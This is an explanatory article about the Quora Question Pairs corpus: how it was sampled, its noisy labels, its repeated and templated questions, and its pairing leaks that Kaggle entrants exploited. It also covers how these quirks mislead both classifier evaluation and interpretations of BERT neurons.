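# Quirks of question-pair datasets and how they shape what language models appear to learn

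## Question-pair corpora and how researchers read patterns out of a model

A question-pair corpus is a fixed collection of question pairs, each labelled by whether the two questions ask the same thing. Such data is useful to question-and-answer websites because their users often ask what someone has already asked in other words. The best-known example is Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a set of about 404,000 labelled pairs that Quora released in 2017.

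Many researchers use QQP to train and test programs that recognise duplicate questions. Others ignore the labels and use the questions as a large stock of English sentences, which they feed to a language model to study what happens inside it. In both kinds of work, the results can be affected by recurring questions, favourite phrasings, the interests of Quora's users, or the way Quora picked the pairs.

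### The task, and how Quora built the data

Quora wants a single page for each distinct question, so that readers find all the answers in one place and writers do not have to split their audience. Baselight's *First Quora Dataset Release* reproduces the company's announcement of the data, which gives an example of two questions with the same answer that should not both exist on the site. One asks for the "most populous" American state, and the other asks which state has the most people.

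Explosion, a software company, included an opposite example among the samples in a 2017 blog post. One user asked for the best digital marketing institution in "banglore", and another for the best digital marketing institute in Pune. Almost every word matches, but advice about Bangalore doesn't help someone in Pune, and the pair is labelled "not duplicate". The two examples show why the task interested researchers, since counting shared words would get both wrong.

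Each record in the corpus has six fields: a number for the pair, a number and a text for each of the two questions, and a label of 1 (duplicate) or 0 (not duplicate). In *Natural Language Understanding with the Quora Question Pairs Dataset*, Sharma, Graesser and colleagues (2019) counted 149,263 duplicates (about 37%) and 255,027 non-duplicates (about 63%) in the version they used. A program that always answers "not duplicate" is therefore right about 63% of the time, and an accuracy figure on QQP means little unless it is compared with that baseline.

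The 37% comes from how Quora assembled the corpus. A random sample of pairs would have been useless for training, because two questions picked at random from a large site are almost never duplicates. Quora instead used a sampling method that it did not describe in its announcement, and which returned many more duplicates than non-duplicates. It then added negative examples to make the corpus more balanced. Some of these were pairs of "related questions", which concern similar topics but differ in meaning. Quora called these pairs "one source" of negative examples, so there were presumably others, which it did not name.

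The duplicates and many of the non-duplicates reached the corpus by different paths. Any traces those paths left in the data will tend to correlate with the label, even if they have nothing to do with what the questions mean, and such traces do help predict the label.

Quora warned against treating the questions in the corpus as representative of those people ask on its site, partly because it had combined several sampling procedures and partly because it had cleaned the result, for instance by removing questions with extremely long explanatory details. The corpus therefore has a selection bias, a distortion that comes from how items were chosen. Explosion praised the data as "large, real, and relevant", in contrast to an earlier corpus of rather artificial sentence pairs. That is a fair description of the wording, since real people typed these questions for their own reasons, but Quora's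 warning is about which questions and pairings ended up in the file.

The labels in QQP also contain some noise. Quora admits this in its warnings about the dataset, which Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, repeats on its page for a repackaged version. The noise is easy to find. Sharma and colleagues came across "What bird is this?" and "What is this bird?" with the label "not duplicate". The preview on the Hugging Face page shows a question about eating egg whites every day and one about eating peanuts every day labelled as duplicates. Other cases are matters of judgement. QQP treats asking whether there is any difference between Pepsi and Coca-Cola as a different question from asking what the difference is, though most people who answered the first would go on to answer the second.

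### What researchers use it for

The data reached a wide public through a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Entrants received 404,290 labelled pairs to train on and had to predict labels for 2,345,795 more. According to one medal winner's account, *Identifying Duplicate Quora Question Pairs*, 3,307 teams took part. Such contests score only the predicted labels, whether or not a program compares meanings to produce them.

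QQP gained a more official standing when *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) made it one of nine tasks in a benchmark for language understanding, a shared test on which researchers compare their models. The GLUE version has about 364,000 training pairs and 391,000 test pairs, and Wang and colleagues noted that duplicates are not equally common in the two. They based all nine tasks on existing datasets that the field already regarded as hard and interesting, so QQP came into the benchmark with Quora's choices intact. GLUE's stated purpose was to favour models with general knowledge of language that carries over from task to task. Readers therefore had some reason to take a good QQP score as a sign of such knowledge, rather than only of skill at sorting the pairs Quora happened to select.

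QQP is also used to train sentence-embedding models, which turn each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. This makes it possible to search a large collection by meaning. The version of QQP on Hugging Face, which serves this purpose, has 101,762 entries, each containing a question, a duplicate of it and a set of similar questions that are not duplicates. Training makes the number lists for the question and its duplicate more alike, and makes those for the other questions less like them. This version was still in use in August 2026, when its page showed 196 downloads over the previous month. That figure is small, but it covers only one of the forms in which QQP circulates, so it is weak evidence of how widely people still use the corpus.

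Several experiments on QQP also use a companion corpus from GLUE called QNLI (Question-answering Natural Language Inference), which pairs each question with a sentence from Wikipedia. The task is to say whether the sentence contains the answer. Wang and colleagues made QNLI from an older collection in which annotators had written questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They paired every question with every sentence of its paragraph and discarded the pairs with few words in common. To stop a model from relying on resemblance alone, they then kept all the cases in which the sentence most similar to the question did not contain the answer, along with an equal number in which the right sentence was the most similar but another came a close second. Even so, the first release had a flaw that let a model solve an easier problem than the intended one, and they had to replace it. That such a flaw appeared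 in pairs designed to prevent shortcuts is a reason for caution with QQP, where Quora added negatives mainly to correct the ratio of positives to negatives.

Researchers have built similar corpora from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites on subjects from programming to cooking. To keep the sites organised, users mark a new question as a duplicate by linking it to an older one, and researchers use these links to label pairs. The Stack Exchange sets are a useful comparison because their labels come from this process and their topics are often more technical than Quora's. A program that has learned to recognise duplicates in general, and not just Quora's, should also do reasonably well on them.

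### Looking inside BERT

Much of the evidence about QQP and the inner workings of models concerns BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT learned largely by predicting words that its developers had blanked out of Wikipedia articles and books. It takes in text and returns numbers that represent it, rather than writing text as a chatbot does.

BERT first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In the standard smaller version of BERT, each vector has 768 numbers and passes through twelve layers, each of which revises every token's vector using the others. BERT also places a marker called CLS (for "classification") before the text. The marker corresponds to no word, but its vector goes through the same layers and picks up information from the whole input. Researchers often use its final vector,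 called the CLS embedding, as a summary of the sentence. Other ways to summarize the sentence, such as averaging the vectors of all the tokens, may give different results.

When a task involves two texts, BERT reads them together. *Attention Flows* (2020) shows the input order for QNLI: the CLS marker, a question such as "What percentage of this farmland grows wheat?", a separator marker, a Wikipedia sentence, and a closing marker. To make BERT detect duplicate questions, a developer replaces the question and sentence with two questions and attaches a small classifier to the CLS embedding. Training on labelled pairs then adjusts the classifier and BERT's weights (its internal settings) so that the output matches the labels as often as possible. This further training on a particular task is called fine-tuning.

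Researchers can inspect a model without fine-tuning it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took BERT as Google had released it and fed it single sentences, including 164,246 questions from QQP and 58,645 Wikipedia sentences from QNLI. They discarded the labels and kept each sentence's CLS embedding to find out whether individual parts of the embedding had a meaning that a person could recognise.

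The simplest part to look at is a neuron, which here means one of the 768 positions in the embedding. The number at that position is the neuron's activation for the sentence. But a model might also store a concept across many positions, so researchers also look at directions. A direction is a line through the space of embeddings, given by a vector v of 768 numbers. To measure how far a sentence with embedding x lies along it, researchers take the dot product of x and v, which means multiplying them position by position and adding up the results.

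x · v = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … + x₇₆₈v₇₆₈

If v has a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, the sum is the activation of the neuron at that position, so a single neuron is a special case of a direction.

In an invented example with three neurons, sentence A has the embedding (0.2, −0.5, 0.9) and sentence B has (0.7, 0.1, 0.3). On the third neuron, A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.3. Along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), A scores 0.12 − 0.40 = −0.28 and B scores 0.42 + 0.08 = 0.50. A ranks above B on the neuron but below B along the direction, although their embeddings haven't changed.

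To interpret a neuron or a direction, Bolukbasi and colleagues computed this score for every sentence in a corpus and read the ten with the highest scores, called the top-activating sentences. If all ten concern mathematics or contain quoted speech, a researcher might conclude that the neuron detects mathematics or quoted speech. Before anyone tried the method on BERT, researchers had used it to find units in image-recognition networks that respond to particular objects. Researchers can also work without a corpus by constructing an input that activates the neuron as strongly as possible, but real sentences are easier to obtain, and a corpus like QQP contains hundreds of thousands of them.

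The ten sentences are the highest scorers only in that corpus, which limits what they can show about the neuron. They make up about 0.006% of its 164,246 questions, and those questions are an unusual sample of English. If the neuron responds even more strongly to a kind of sentence that nobody writes on Quora, the list will not include it.

### How a quirk of the corpus gets into a result

Suppose that in some question-pair corpus, pairs that name two different cities nearly always have the label "not duplicate". A classifier trained on it may learn the rule that different city names mean different questions. The rule works well on that corpus but fails when a question about hotels in Bombay is paired with the same question about hotels in Mumbai, because both names refer to one city. Such a rule is a shortcut, meaning that it gives right answers on one corpus without the ability that the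 task is meant to measure. Because the model learned the rule in training, the rule is stored in its weights and remains there when the model is used on other data.

Suppose instead that a researcher takes BERT without fine-tuning, ranks Quora questions by how strongly they activate one neuron, and finds that the top ten all ask about colleges in Indian cities. The researcher concludes that the neuron encodes Indian colleges. But the neuron may respond to something broader, such as a proper name near the end of a short sentence, and college questions may just be the strongest examples in QQP. If so, ranking Wikipedia sentences the same way would produce a quite different list. BERT has learned nothing from QQP here, because its weights never changed. The dataset's quirk affected which sentences the researcher inspected, and so led them to describe the model incorrectly.

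Bolukbasi and colleagues make this distinction in their conclusion. They point out that a model trained on one dataset may do badly on another, which is a classic problem of machine learning. They found a different problem, that an interpretation can seem valid on one dataset and fail to carry over to another. In both cases something that held on Quora questions stops holding elsewhere, but the two failures call for different checks. Researchers can catch a shortcut by measuring the classifier's accuracy on new labeled pairs. They can catch a mistaken interpretation by showing the same model other sentences, which don't need labels.

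The added negatives and faulty labels in QQP can do harm in training, but they don't matter when a researcher inspects single questions and ignores the labels. Stock phrasings and the interests of Quora's users can affect both kinds of work, and so, probably, can the many rewordings that a corpus of duplicates contains by design. Rewordings of one question are likely to have similar embeddings, so if one scores high on a neuron, another may well score high too. The list of top-scoring questions will then suggest a more coherent pattern than the neuron actually responds to.

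A single study can also combine the two routes by fine-tuning BERT on QQP and then using QQP questions to see what it has learned. A pattern found this way could come from the training, the questions, or both, and further study of the same questions will not show which. Two comparisons would help. If BERT shows the same pattern on the same questions before fine-tuning, the fine-tuning did not create it. If the fine-tuned model does not show the pattern on other text, the description of the pattern was too narrow or wrong, whatever the model had learned from Quora.

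## Repeated questions, stock templates and community phrasing in the Quora data

Much of the text in QQP is repetitive, in three ways. Some questions appear word for word in several pairs. Others are near-copies that ask the same thing in almost the same words. Still others fill the same sentence template with different words, so they look alike but ask about different things. Deleting exact copies from the corpus leaves the near-copies and the templated questions.

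### Identical questions

Sharma and colleagues counted 537,933 distinct questions in the 404,290 pairs. Of these, 111,780 (20.8%) occur in more than one pair, and one question occurs 158 times. Their paper mistakenly states that 79.22% of questions appear more than once, which is the share that appear exactly once.

Even the correct figure understates how much repetition a program encounters when it reads the whole corpus. The pairs contain 808,580 question slots, two per pair. The 426,153 questions that appear once fill one slot each. The other 382,427 slots, or 47% of the total, hold the 111,780 repeated questions, which appear 3.4 times each on average. So almost half the time a program reads a question in QQP, the same question also appears elsewhere in the corpus. If researchers split the pairs at random into training and test sets, many questions will land in both, which makes the test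 easier than it looks.

An excerpt on Hugging Face seems to show that Quora used some questions in more than one pair. Most questions in the excerpt have ID numbers around 537,790, close to the total that Sharma and colleagues counted, so Quora probably numbered questions in the order they first appeared. But one pair, labeled "not duplicate", has the numbers 8680 and 43305. It combines a question about names for an art blog with "Why are video games so addictive?" Both had presumably appeared in other pairs much earlier in the file.

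### Near-copies and clusters

People keep asking about weight loss, for example. One QQP pair on Hugging Face is "What are the best ways to lose weight?" and "What are the ways of losing weight?" The corpus also has "How do I lose weight fast?", "What is the best weight loss method?" and the garbled "How can I lose weight loss?" Some near-copies differ by a single word, such as "How do I set the font size in Quora?" and "How could I set the font size in Quora?"

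Researchers can use the labels to collect such questions. If question A is a duplicate of B, and B is a duplicate of C, then A should also be a duplicate of C, even if Quora never paired them. Following these links through the whole corpus produces clusters of questions that all supposedly ask the same thing. *Large Scale Question Paraphrase Retrieval with Smoothed Deep Metric Learning* (2019) reports 60,312 such clusters. The corpus has about two and a half duplicate pairs for every cluster, so many clusters must contain more than two questions. (The comparison is approximate, because the same paper gives a total of 556,107 questions, about 18,000 more than Sharma and colleagues found.)

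The method assumes that if question A duplicates B and B duplicates C, then A duplicates C, which is true only if the labellers were strict. Someone might accept "How do I lose weight?" as a duplicate of "How do I lose weight fast?", and the latter as a duplicate of a question about losing ten kilos in a month. The first and last questions would then share a cluster, though a doctor would answer them differently. One careless label can also join two unrelated clusters. The 60,312 clusters are therefore groups of questions that Quora's labels connect, and a careful reader might split some of them.

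### How to find templates

A simple way to start looking for templates is to count how many questions begin with the same few words. In a run of 100 pairs (200 questions) from the GLUE test set shown on Hugging Face, 19 questions begin with "What is the", 13 with "What are some" and 11 with "How can I". Together, these three openings account for 43 questions, more than a fifth of the sample.

Most of that is ordinary English, since any large collection of questions will have many that begin with "What is the". Longer openings are more informative. Few people would independently begin a question with "What is the best preparation method to pass Cisco", yet two questions in the sample do, and they differ only in the exam number.

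The next step is to replace names and numbers with slots and count how many questions become identical. The first four templates in the table below come from the same 100 pairs, and the last two come from the set of questions and duplicates that Hugging Face repackaged for training embedding models.

| Template | Fillers in the data |
|---|---|
| What is the best preparation method to pass Cisco NUMBER Exam? | 210–260; 600-501 |
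| Which is a suitable inpatient drug and alcohol rehab center in PLACE County IL? | Randolph; Adams |
| Where can I watch SHOW Episode NUMBER subbed fast online? | One Piece, 744; Tonkatsu DJ Agetaro, 9 |
| What is the origin of the NAME meme? | "snek"; "soon" |
| Has THING been scientifically tested? | money; Ancient Greece; wizard magic |
| What is your review of THING? | Child Support; Raipur Institute Of Technology |

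These templates probably have different origins. "What is your review of" seems to be a standard way of asking for opinions on Quora, though it is awkward when applied to a subject like child support. The rehab question reads more like advertising, as if someone wanted a page for every county in Illinois. The reason for asking whether Ancient Greece has been scientifically tested is unclear. Some of these questions look as if someone produced them in bulk, which casts doubt on the previous section's assumption that real people typed the questions in QQP for their own reasons.

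Replacing only names and numbers with slots misses many templates, because the words that vary can be ordinary ones. The sample includes a pair about jobs after a PhD in biology or physics, and another about bad habits people pick up from physics or from vim, a text editor. *Factorising Meaning and Form for Intent-Preserving Paraphrasing* (2021) describes a broader method, developed for a program that rewords questions. It keeps stopwords (very common words such as "what", "is" and "of") and replaces other phrases with their grammatical type. "What is the origin of the snek meme?" becomes something like "What is NOUN PHRASE of NOUN PHRASE?"

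That pattern also fits "What is the capital of France?", which nobody would call the same template as the question about the meme. The number of templates depends on how much of each sentence the researcher replaces. Replacing only names and numbers makes the count too low, while replacing every noun phrase groups questions that share only English grammar. A reasonable compromise is to run both versions, then read the largest groups and discard those whose questions share only common words.

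Inconsistent capitalisation and spelling also make names in QQP hard to identify and match. Le, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Improve Quora Question Pair Dataset for Question Similarity Task*, ran a standard name-recognition program on QQP to compare the people, places and organisations in each pair. The program often failed because Quora's users leave names without capitals and capitalise ordinary words. In one question it labelled "Hillary of Donald" as a single person and "Person" as an organisation. It also could not match Bengaluru with Bangalore, two names for the same city. Filling slots with such a tool will therefore miss some of the templates.

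### How common the templates are

The published figures cover particular templates or groups of phrases, and a single template can produce hundreds of pairs. In *Quora Question Duplication*, Dadashov, Sakshuwong and Yu found about 235 pairs built on a template that asks about the significance of the Battle of the Somme and then how it compares with another battle, such as that of France, Riyadh, Taiyuan or Eslands River.

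The labels on these pairs are inconsistent. A pair that compares the Somme with Riyadh in one question and with France in the other is labelled "duplicate". Another pair, with Taiyuan and Eslands River, is labelled "not duplicate", although its two questions are related in exactly the same way. Dadashov and colleagues suggest that Quora may have planted these pairs to test its labellers. That would explain the strange questions, but it would also mean that Quora left its test items in the released data.

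*Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (2022) gives counts for groups of phrases that appear in both questions of a pair. One group includes pairs in which both questions contain "candy imported", "lose weight" or "writing skills", and has 1,257 duplicates and 93 non-duplicates. "Lose weight" belongs there because many people ask about it in slightly different words. "Candy imported" looks like part of a template. The paper also lists "saltwater taffy", a kind of candy, and the longer phrase "candy imported in", which ends where a country's name would go. So the group seems to contain both near-copies and questions that fill the same template with different words.

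Another group has the opposite imbalance, with 16 duplicates and 349 non-duplicates. In some of its pairs, both questions contain a word so rare that the program had replaced it with a marker for unknown words. The questions "What is the finboci?" and "What is the jorokraken?" from the GLUE test set follow the same pattern, though their labels are not public. Such questions differ only in the rare word, so a program that has neither word in its vocabulary cannot distinguish them.

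### The community and the moment

The questions in QQP also show who was using Quora, and when. Many are about Indian examinations. Users ask which books a particular student used for the JEE, the entrance examination for engineering colleges, and which coaching classes in Mumbai are good for the GATE, the entrance examination for postgraduate engineering courses. Others ask for the date of a railway recruitment examination. In one pair on Hugging Face, one question is about Marathi literature and the other is about Kannada literature, both for the "UPSC mains", a stage of the examination for India's civil service.

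Users also write in the English of their community. In "What is the full form of ICC?", "full form" means what an abbreviation stands for, a usage that is common in India and rare in Britain or America. To "crack" the GRE, an American test for graduate school admission, means to do well on it. In one pair, both questions are about the best laptop under 30,000, but only the second mentions rupees.

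Many questions refer to events of late 2016, shortly before Quora released the data. That November, the Indian government withdrew the 500 and 1,000 rupee notes. One user asked whether burning a 1,000 rupee note would make the country poorer, and another asked how the ban would affect Pakistan. One question pair listed on Hugging Face is about India's "surgical strike" against Pakistan in September 2016. Several questions are about why Arnab Goswami, a television journalist, left the channel Times Now.

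The American election appears just as often in the previews. People ask who won the second presidential debate, how Donald Trump would make Mexico pay for a wall, and whom others would vote for. *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* lists "donald trump" among the phrases that often appear in both questions of a duplicate pair, along with "new year" and "world war". Some questions are older, including one about Facebook's funding in 2010 and one about the Delhi election of 2015, so the corpus covers more than a few months.

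Users regularly ask about Quora itself. Three of the 100 test pairs mention it, with questions about how to use the site, how many atheists are on it and which of its questions are famous. Elsewhere, a user complains that Quora keeps marking clear questions as needing improvement. Such questions would rarely appear in a book or an encyclopedia.

The questions also contain formatting specific to Quora. Some begin with a topic and a colon, as in "Indian Men: What scares Indian men?" and "Speed of Light: How fast can we move?" Mathematical questions contain the tags that Quora uses to display formulas. A classifier could use this formatting as a shortcut, and a researcher could mistake a neuron's response to the colon for a response to the topic.

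Most questions are short. Ansari and Sharma (2020), in *Identifying Semantically Duplicate Questions Using Data Science Approach*, found an average length of about 60 characters, though the longest has 1,169. They also dropped 72 rows in which a question had fewer than six characters, often just a question mark or a stray symbol. Theron (2023), in *Contextualizing the Limits of Model & Evaluation Dataset Curation*, used a readability formula to place 73% of QQP pairs at high-school level or below, while more than 88% of pairs in a corpus of news sentences were at college level. The formula needs at least 100 words and Theron had to pad shorter texts, so the exact levels are unreliable, but a gap that large is probably real.

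The Stack Exchange sets differ from QQP in other ways. Ask Ubuntu, one of the sites that researchers use, covers a single operating system. Its users typically write a title and then a longer description, into which they paste commands and error messages. Two people with the same fault may describe different symptoms, so matching their questions requires knowing what causes the fault. Questions on the Stack Exchange site for English usage are about words and grammar, and they often quote the sentence that puzzled the writer.

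Stack Exchange also lets its users close questions that mainly ask for opinions. They would soon close "What is your review of Child Support?" or a question about which candidate people plan to vote for. The sites have their own stock phrases, though, such as "How to install" followed by the name of a program. Ask Ubuntu is also at least as narrow as Quora, and a researcher who finds a pattern on both has still tested it only on questions.

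### Labels that people dispute

The Somme pairs are an extreme case of a wider problem with the labels. Theron looked for a detailed account of how Quora had labelled the pairs and found none. He assumed that the labels came from a mix of human and automatic decisions, whereas Le and colleagues write that people labelled the pairs. Nobody outside Quora seems to know what instructions the labellers had.

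To check the labels, Dadashov and colleagues drew 200 pairs at random and had a person judge them without seeing Quora's labels. The person agreed with Quora on 167 pairs (83.5%) and disagreed on 33. Theron later cited the 83.5% figure as a sign that the labels are unstable. With a sample this small, the true rate of agreement could easily be five percentage points higher or lower.

Dadashov and colleagues point out that their judge did not have the instructions given to Quora's labellers, and a single judge also makes errors, so the 16.5% disagreement rate is not a measure of how many QQP labels are mistaken. If the precision and recall they report for the judge are defined in the usual way, the judge saw a duplicate where Quora did not in 22 of the 33 disagreements, and the reverse in 11. This looks more like a difference in strictness than carelessness. Their best model agreed with Quora's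 labels on 83.8% of its test pairs, about as often as the judge did.

In many of the disputed pairs, one question is broader than the other. Quora's labels count "Were the Clintons paid by the Clinton Foundation?" as a duplicate of a question about whether Chelsea Clinton received $700,000 a year from it. But they don't count a question about what "follow" means on Quora as a duplicate of one that asks about "upvote", "downvote" and "follow" together. In both pairs, an answer to one question would contain an answer to the other or come close to it. A labeller could defend treating such pairs as duplicates or as distinct, but the labels for these two pairs are inconsistent.

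Other labels are harder to defend. One pair on Hugging Face is labeled "not duplicate" even though both questions ask exactly the same thing, how prokaryotic and eukaryotic cells differ. Sharma and colleagues found the opposite mistake in a pair that Quora labels as duplicates, "What programming languages do what?" and "What do all programming languages do?"

Repeated questions make it possible to find some errors automatically. If A is labeled a duplicate of B, and B a duplicate of C, but A and C are labeled different, at least one of the three labels must be wrong, assuming that two duplicates of the same question are also duplicates of each other. *Finding Friends and Flipping Frenemies* (2020) describes a search for such contradictions, which found 88 pairs in the QQP training set and 2 in the test set. That is a tiny number, but the method misses most errors because it can test a "not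 duplicate" label only when a chain of duplicates connects the two questions.

The paper resolved each contradiction by changing the "not duplicate" label to "duplicate", which will sometimes be wrong. In the Somme pairs, for example, the "not duplicate" labels are the sensible ones, since France and Riyadh are different places and the comparisons need different answers. If a chain of wrong "duplicate" labels surrounds a correct "not duplicate", the method changes the correct label and keeps the wrong ones.

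Le and colleagues searched directly for wrong duplicate labels. They fine-tuned BERT on most of QQP, ran it on the remaining 40,431 pairs, and selected the 182 that Quora had labelled as duplicates but that both BERT and their comparison of names classified as different. Five paid workers judged these pairs again, and the majority rejected Quora's label in 150 cases. In one of the mislabelled pairs, one question is about how to get a franchise from McDonald's and the other is about how to get one from INOX, an Indian cinema chain.

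They repeated the check on two tenths of the training data, where the workers rejected 384 of 467 suspect labels in one and 325 of 385 in the other. These rates do not represent the whole corpus, because two automatic methods had already flagged the pairs. The 709 rejected labels come to about 1% of all the pairs in those two tenths, which gives a rough minimum for one kind of error.

Le and colleagues then used their system to change 22,460 labels in the training data, about 6% of the total, and published the result. Most of those changes were of a kind the workers had never checked. At the rate found in the two tenths, the whole training set would contain only about 4,300 suspect pairs of the kind the workers judged. The rest must come from another part of the rule, which replaced Quora's label with BERT's unless the names in the two questions gave a reason not to. The new labels may be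 better on average, but many of them are just the predictions of a model trained on the old labels.

The model had picked up some of the same errors. In one pair, one question asks how temperatures in the Sahara compare with those in the Gobi Desert, and the other asks how they compare with those in the Dasht-e Kavir, a desert in Iran. Quora labels the pair "duplicate", and so did BERT after training. Le and colleagues blame the noisy data. If they are right, BERT learned from QQP that two questions with this sort of template can be duplicates even when they ask about different places.

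People do not pick up the habits of Quora's labellers from a page of instructions. For *Human vs. Muppet* (2019), researchers had five paid workers judge each pair in a sample from GLUE and took the majority answer. On QQP, BERT matched the official labels more often than the workers did when trained on the full data, but less often when trained on only 500 or 1,000 examples. The researchers attribute BERT's advantage partly to the workers' imprecise guidelines and partly to BERT having seen far more examples. With hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs, a program can learn which questions Quora's labellers tended to count as duplicates, even where a sensible person would disagree.

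## How the choice of pairs gives away the answer

A program can predict most of Quora's labels from which questions the corpus pairs with which, without using the text of the questions. Kaggle contestants discovered this in 2017, and Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) measured the effect on QQP and five other corpora in *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*. They call a property a leakage feature if it predicts a pair's label but has nothing to do with the pair's meaning.

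### Three features that ignore the text

Zhang and colleagues studied three such features: how many times the first question occurs in the corpus, how many times the second occurs, and how many other questions the corpus pairs with both. The corpus can be drawn as a network, with a dot for each question and a line for each pair. The first two features are then the number of lines that meet at each question's dot, and the third is the number of neighbours the two dots share.

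Their example has six questions and six pairs: 1–2, 1–3, 1–5, 2–3, 2–4 and 2–6. Question 1 has three neighbours (2, 3 and 5), question 2 has four (1, 3, 4 and 6), question 3 has two (1 and 2), and the others have one each. These neighbours determine the features of each pair.

| Pair | Occurrences of first question | Occurrences of second question | Shared neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 3 | 4 | 1 (question 3) |
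| 1–3 | 3 | 2 | 1 (question 2) |
| 1–5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2–3 | 4 | 2 | 1 (question 1) |
| 2–4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2–6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Questions 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, so each pair among them has a shared neighbour. Questions 4, 5 and 6 each connect to the rest of the network by a single line. In QQP, pairs inside triangles tend to be duplicates, while pairs that include a question with only one line tend not to be.

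Zhang and colleagues gave the three numbers to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. It classified 79.63% of 10,000 test pairs correctly, where guessing would get 50% because half the pairs were duplicates. A random forest that used 15 surface measures, such as the difference in length and the share of words in common, reached only 68.20%. An LSTM, a neural network that reads the words of a question in order, reached 82.58%, a figure they took from earlier work. The LSTM was therefore about three percentage points more accurate than the forest that knew only how Quora had paired the questions.

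Shared neighbours provide nearly all of the predictive power. On their own they gave 79.66%, slightly more than all three features together, while the two occurrence counts alone gave 74.75%.

The features use the pairings in both the training and test data, but never the test labels. This works on a finished dataset, but it would be impossible on Quora itself, where a new question arrives without a list of questions that someone has chosen to compare it with.

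Zhang and colleagues suspect the pattern comes from the non-duplicates Quora added to balance the corpus. A "related question" added as a negative example may appear only once, paired with a popular question that appears many times. This would explain why two frequent questions are usually duplicates, while a frequent question and a rare one usually aren't. It would also explain the triangles, if Quora's original method drew many pairs from the same group of near-copies. But Quora never described that method, so the explanation is still a guess.

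### How Kaggle contestants used it

Contestants called these "magic features". InData Labs' *How to Win Kaggle Competition Based on an NLP Task* (2017), an account by a team that won a silver medal, reports that many entrants were surprised to find useful information in the structure of the data. The magic features had such a strong influence that the team gave its neural network a third input for hand-made features, in addition to the two for the questions.

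shubh24 (2017), a contestant who finished in the top 12%, built the network of questions from the test pairs as well as the training pairs, since counting lines requires no labels. The extra two million or so pairs helped a good deal, although by the same account most of them were computer-generated decoys meant to prevent cheating. Entrants argued about whether those who knew of the magic features should publish them to make the contest fair. Guts (2017), another contestant, showed a slide of a final model with about 200 features, where one group appears simply as "Leaks", followed by a shrug drawn in punctuation marks.

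They found another clue in the questions' ID numbers. The share of duplicates falls as the numbers rise, and shubh24 guessed that this was because Quora had become better at preventing duplicates over time. But Quora probably numbered questions in the order they first appeared in the file, and a question that occurs many times will usually have appeared early and received a low number. The fall in duplicates could therefore be partly another effect of frequency.

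Contestants also worked out that duplicates were much rarer in the contest's test data, at an estimated 16% or 17%. They did this by submitting the same probability for every pair. The score for such an entry depends only on the share of duplicates, so they could calculate that share and then scale down their real predictions.

None of this helps to recognise duplicate questions on a website. InData Labs conceded that the contestants' solutions would not work in real life if these characteristics are not typical of Quora's questions as a whole.

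### The same test on other corpora

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on five more corpora. SNLI and MultiNLI contain pairs of sentences labelled by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. MSRP contains pairs of sentences from news reports, labelled by whether they are paraphrases. SICK has both kinds of label, and for the paraphrase version Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as a match if people had rated it above 3.6 for relatedness. ByteDance comes from a Kaggle contest on fake news. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and the column headed "more network features" shows the results when subtler measures of a pair's position in the network are added.

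| Corpus | Always the commonest label | Three leakage features | More network features | LSTM reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 50.0 | 79.6 | 80.5 | 82.6 |
| ByteDance | 68.6 | 78.2 | 85.7 | 86.5 |
| SICK (relatedness) | 50.3 | 55.5 | 56.3 | 70.2 |
| SNLI | 33.7 | 36.6 | 39.1 | 77.6 |
| SICK (inference) | 56.7 | 56.7 | 57.5 | 71.3 |
| MSRP | 66.5 | 66.7 | 67.9 | 70.6 |
| MultiNLI (matched) | 35.6 | 32.1 | 32.7 | 66.9 |

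Zhang and colleagues conclude that four of the six corpora, including SNLI and SICK, are significantly biased. That is fair if the question is whether any bias exists, but the leakage features perform far worse than the LSTM on SNLI and SICK. They come close to replacing the text only in QQP and ByteDance.

The SNLI result at least has a known cause. Its compilers showed people a sentence and asked them to write others that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. Some writers saved effort by reusing the same sentence for many prompts. The more often a written sentence recurs in SNLI, the more likely it is to be labelled as following from its prompt. So QQP's particular bias does not apply to paired sentences in general, and each corpus has to be checked separately.

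### How a program that reads only text picks up the pattern

An ordinary text classifier receives the words of one pair at a time, without the network of pairs. But the words identify the question, and a question that occurs in fifty pairs will come up about fifty times in training. If most of those pairs are duplicates, the classifier can learn to favour "duplicate" whenever that question or a similarly worded one appears. InData Labs similarly noted that models built on TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives rare words more weight, make implicit use of how often a question occurs.

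The linear models of Sharma and colleagues show how far a classifier can get this way, though their paper does not draw this conclusion. They counted the words and short phrases in each question, and they treated "weight" in the first question and "weight" in the second as two separate features. A linear classifier learns one number for each feature and adds up the numbers for the features that are present. Its score for a pair therefore has the form

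score = f(question 1) + g(question 2)

No part of the sum depends on both questions at once, so such a classifier cannot check whether the two questions share a word, let alone whether they mean the same thing. It can learn only that certain words and phrases make a duplicate more likely wherever they occur.

Even so, a support vector machine (SVM), here a type of linear classifier, reached 78.8% accuracy using phrases of up to three words, compared with 63.1% for always answering "not duplicate". After tuning, it reached 80.9% on the test set, half a percentage point below an LSTM on the same data. If the SVM used the features that Sharma and colleagues describe for their other linear models, as appears to be the case, an accuracy of 80% on QQP is no evidence that a program compares the two questions.

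### Splits that share no questions

The SVM had an advantage in that test. Sharma and colleagues had divided the pairs at random into training, validation and test sets, so many questions occurred in more than one. They also made a second division in which no question appears in two sets. On its validation set, the same SVM scored 65.9%. More than four-fifths of its lead over the 63.1% baseline had vanished. (One table in the paper attributes scores of about 80% to this second division, but some of its entries are identical to those for the random one, so the caption is probably wrong.)

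Sharma and colleagues report that all their neural networks lost about 10%, which would leave the best of them, previously at 83.4%, at roughly 73% to 75%. Their tree-based models, which used 25 simple measures such as the lengths of the questions and the number of words they share, did equally well on both divisions. The best of these had scored 75.7%, so without familiar questions, the neural networks seem to have had no advantage over the tree-based models.

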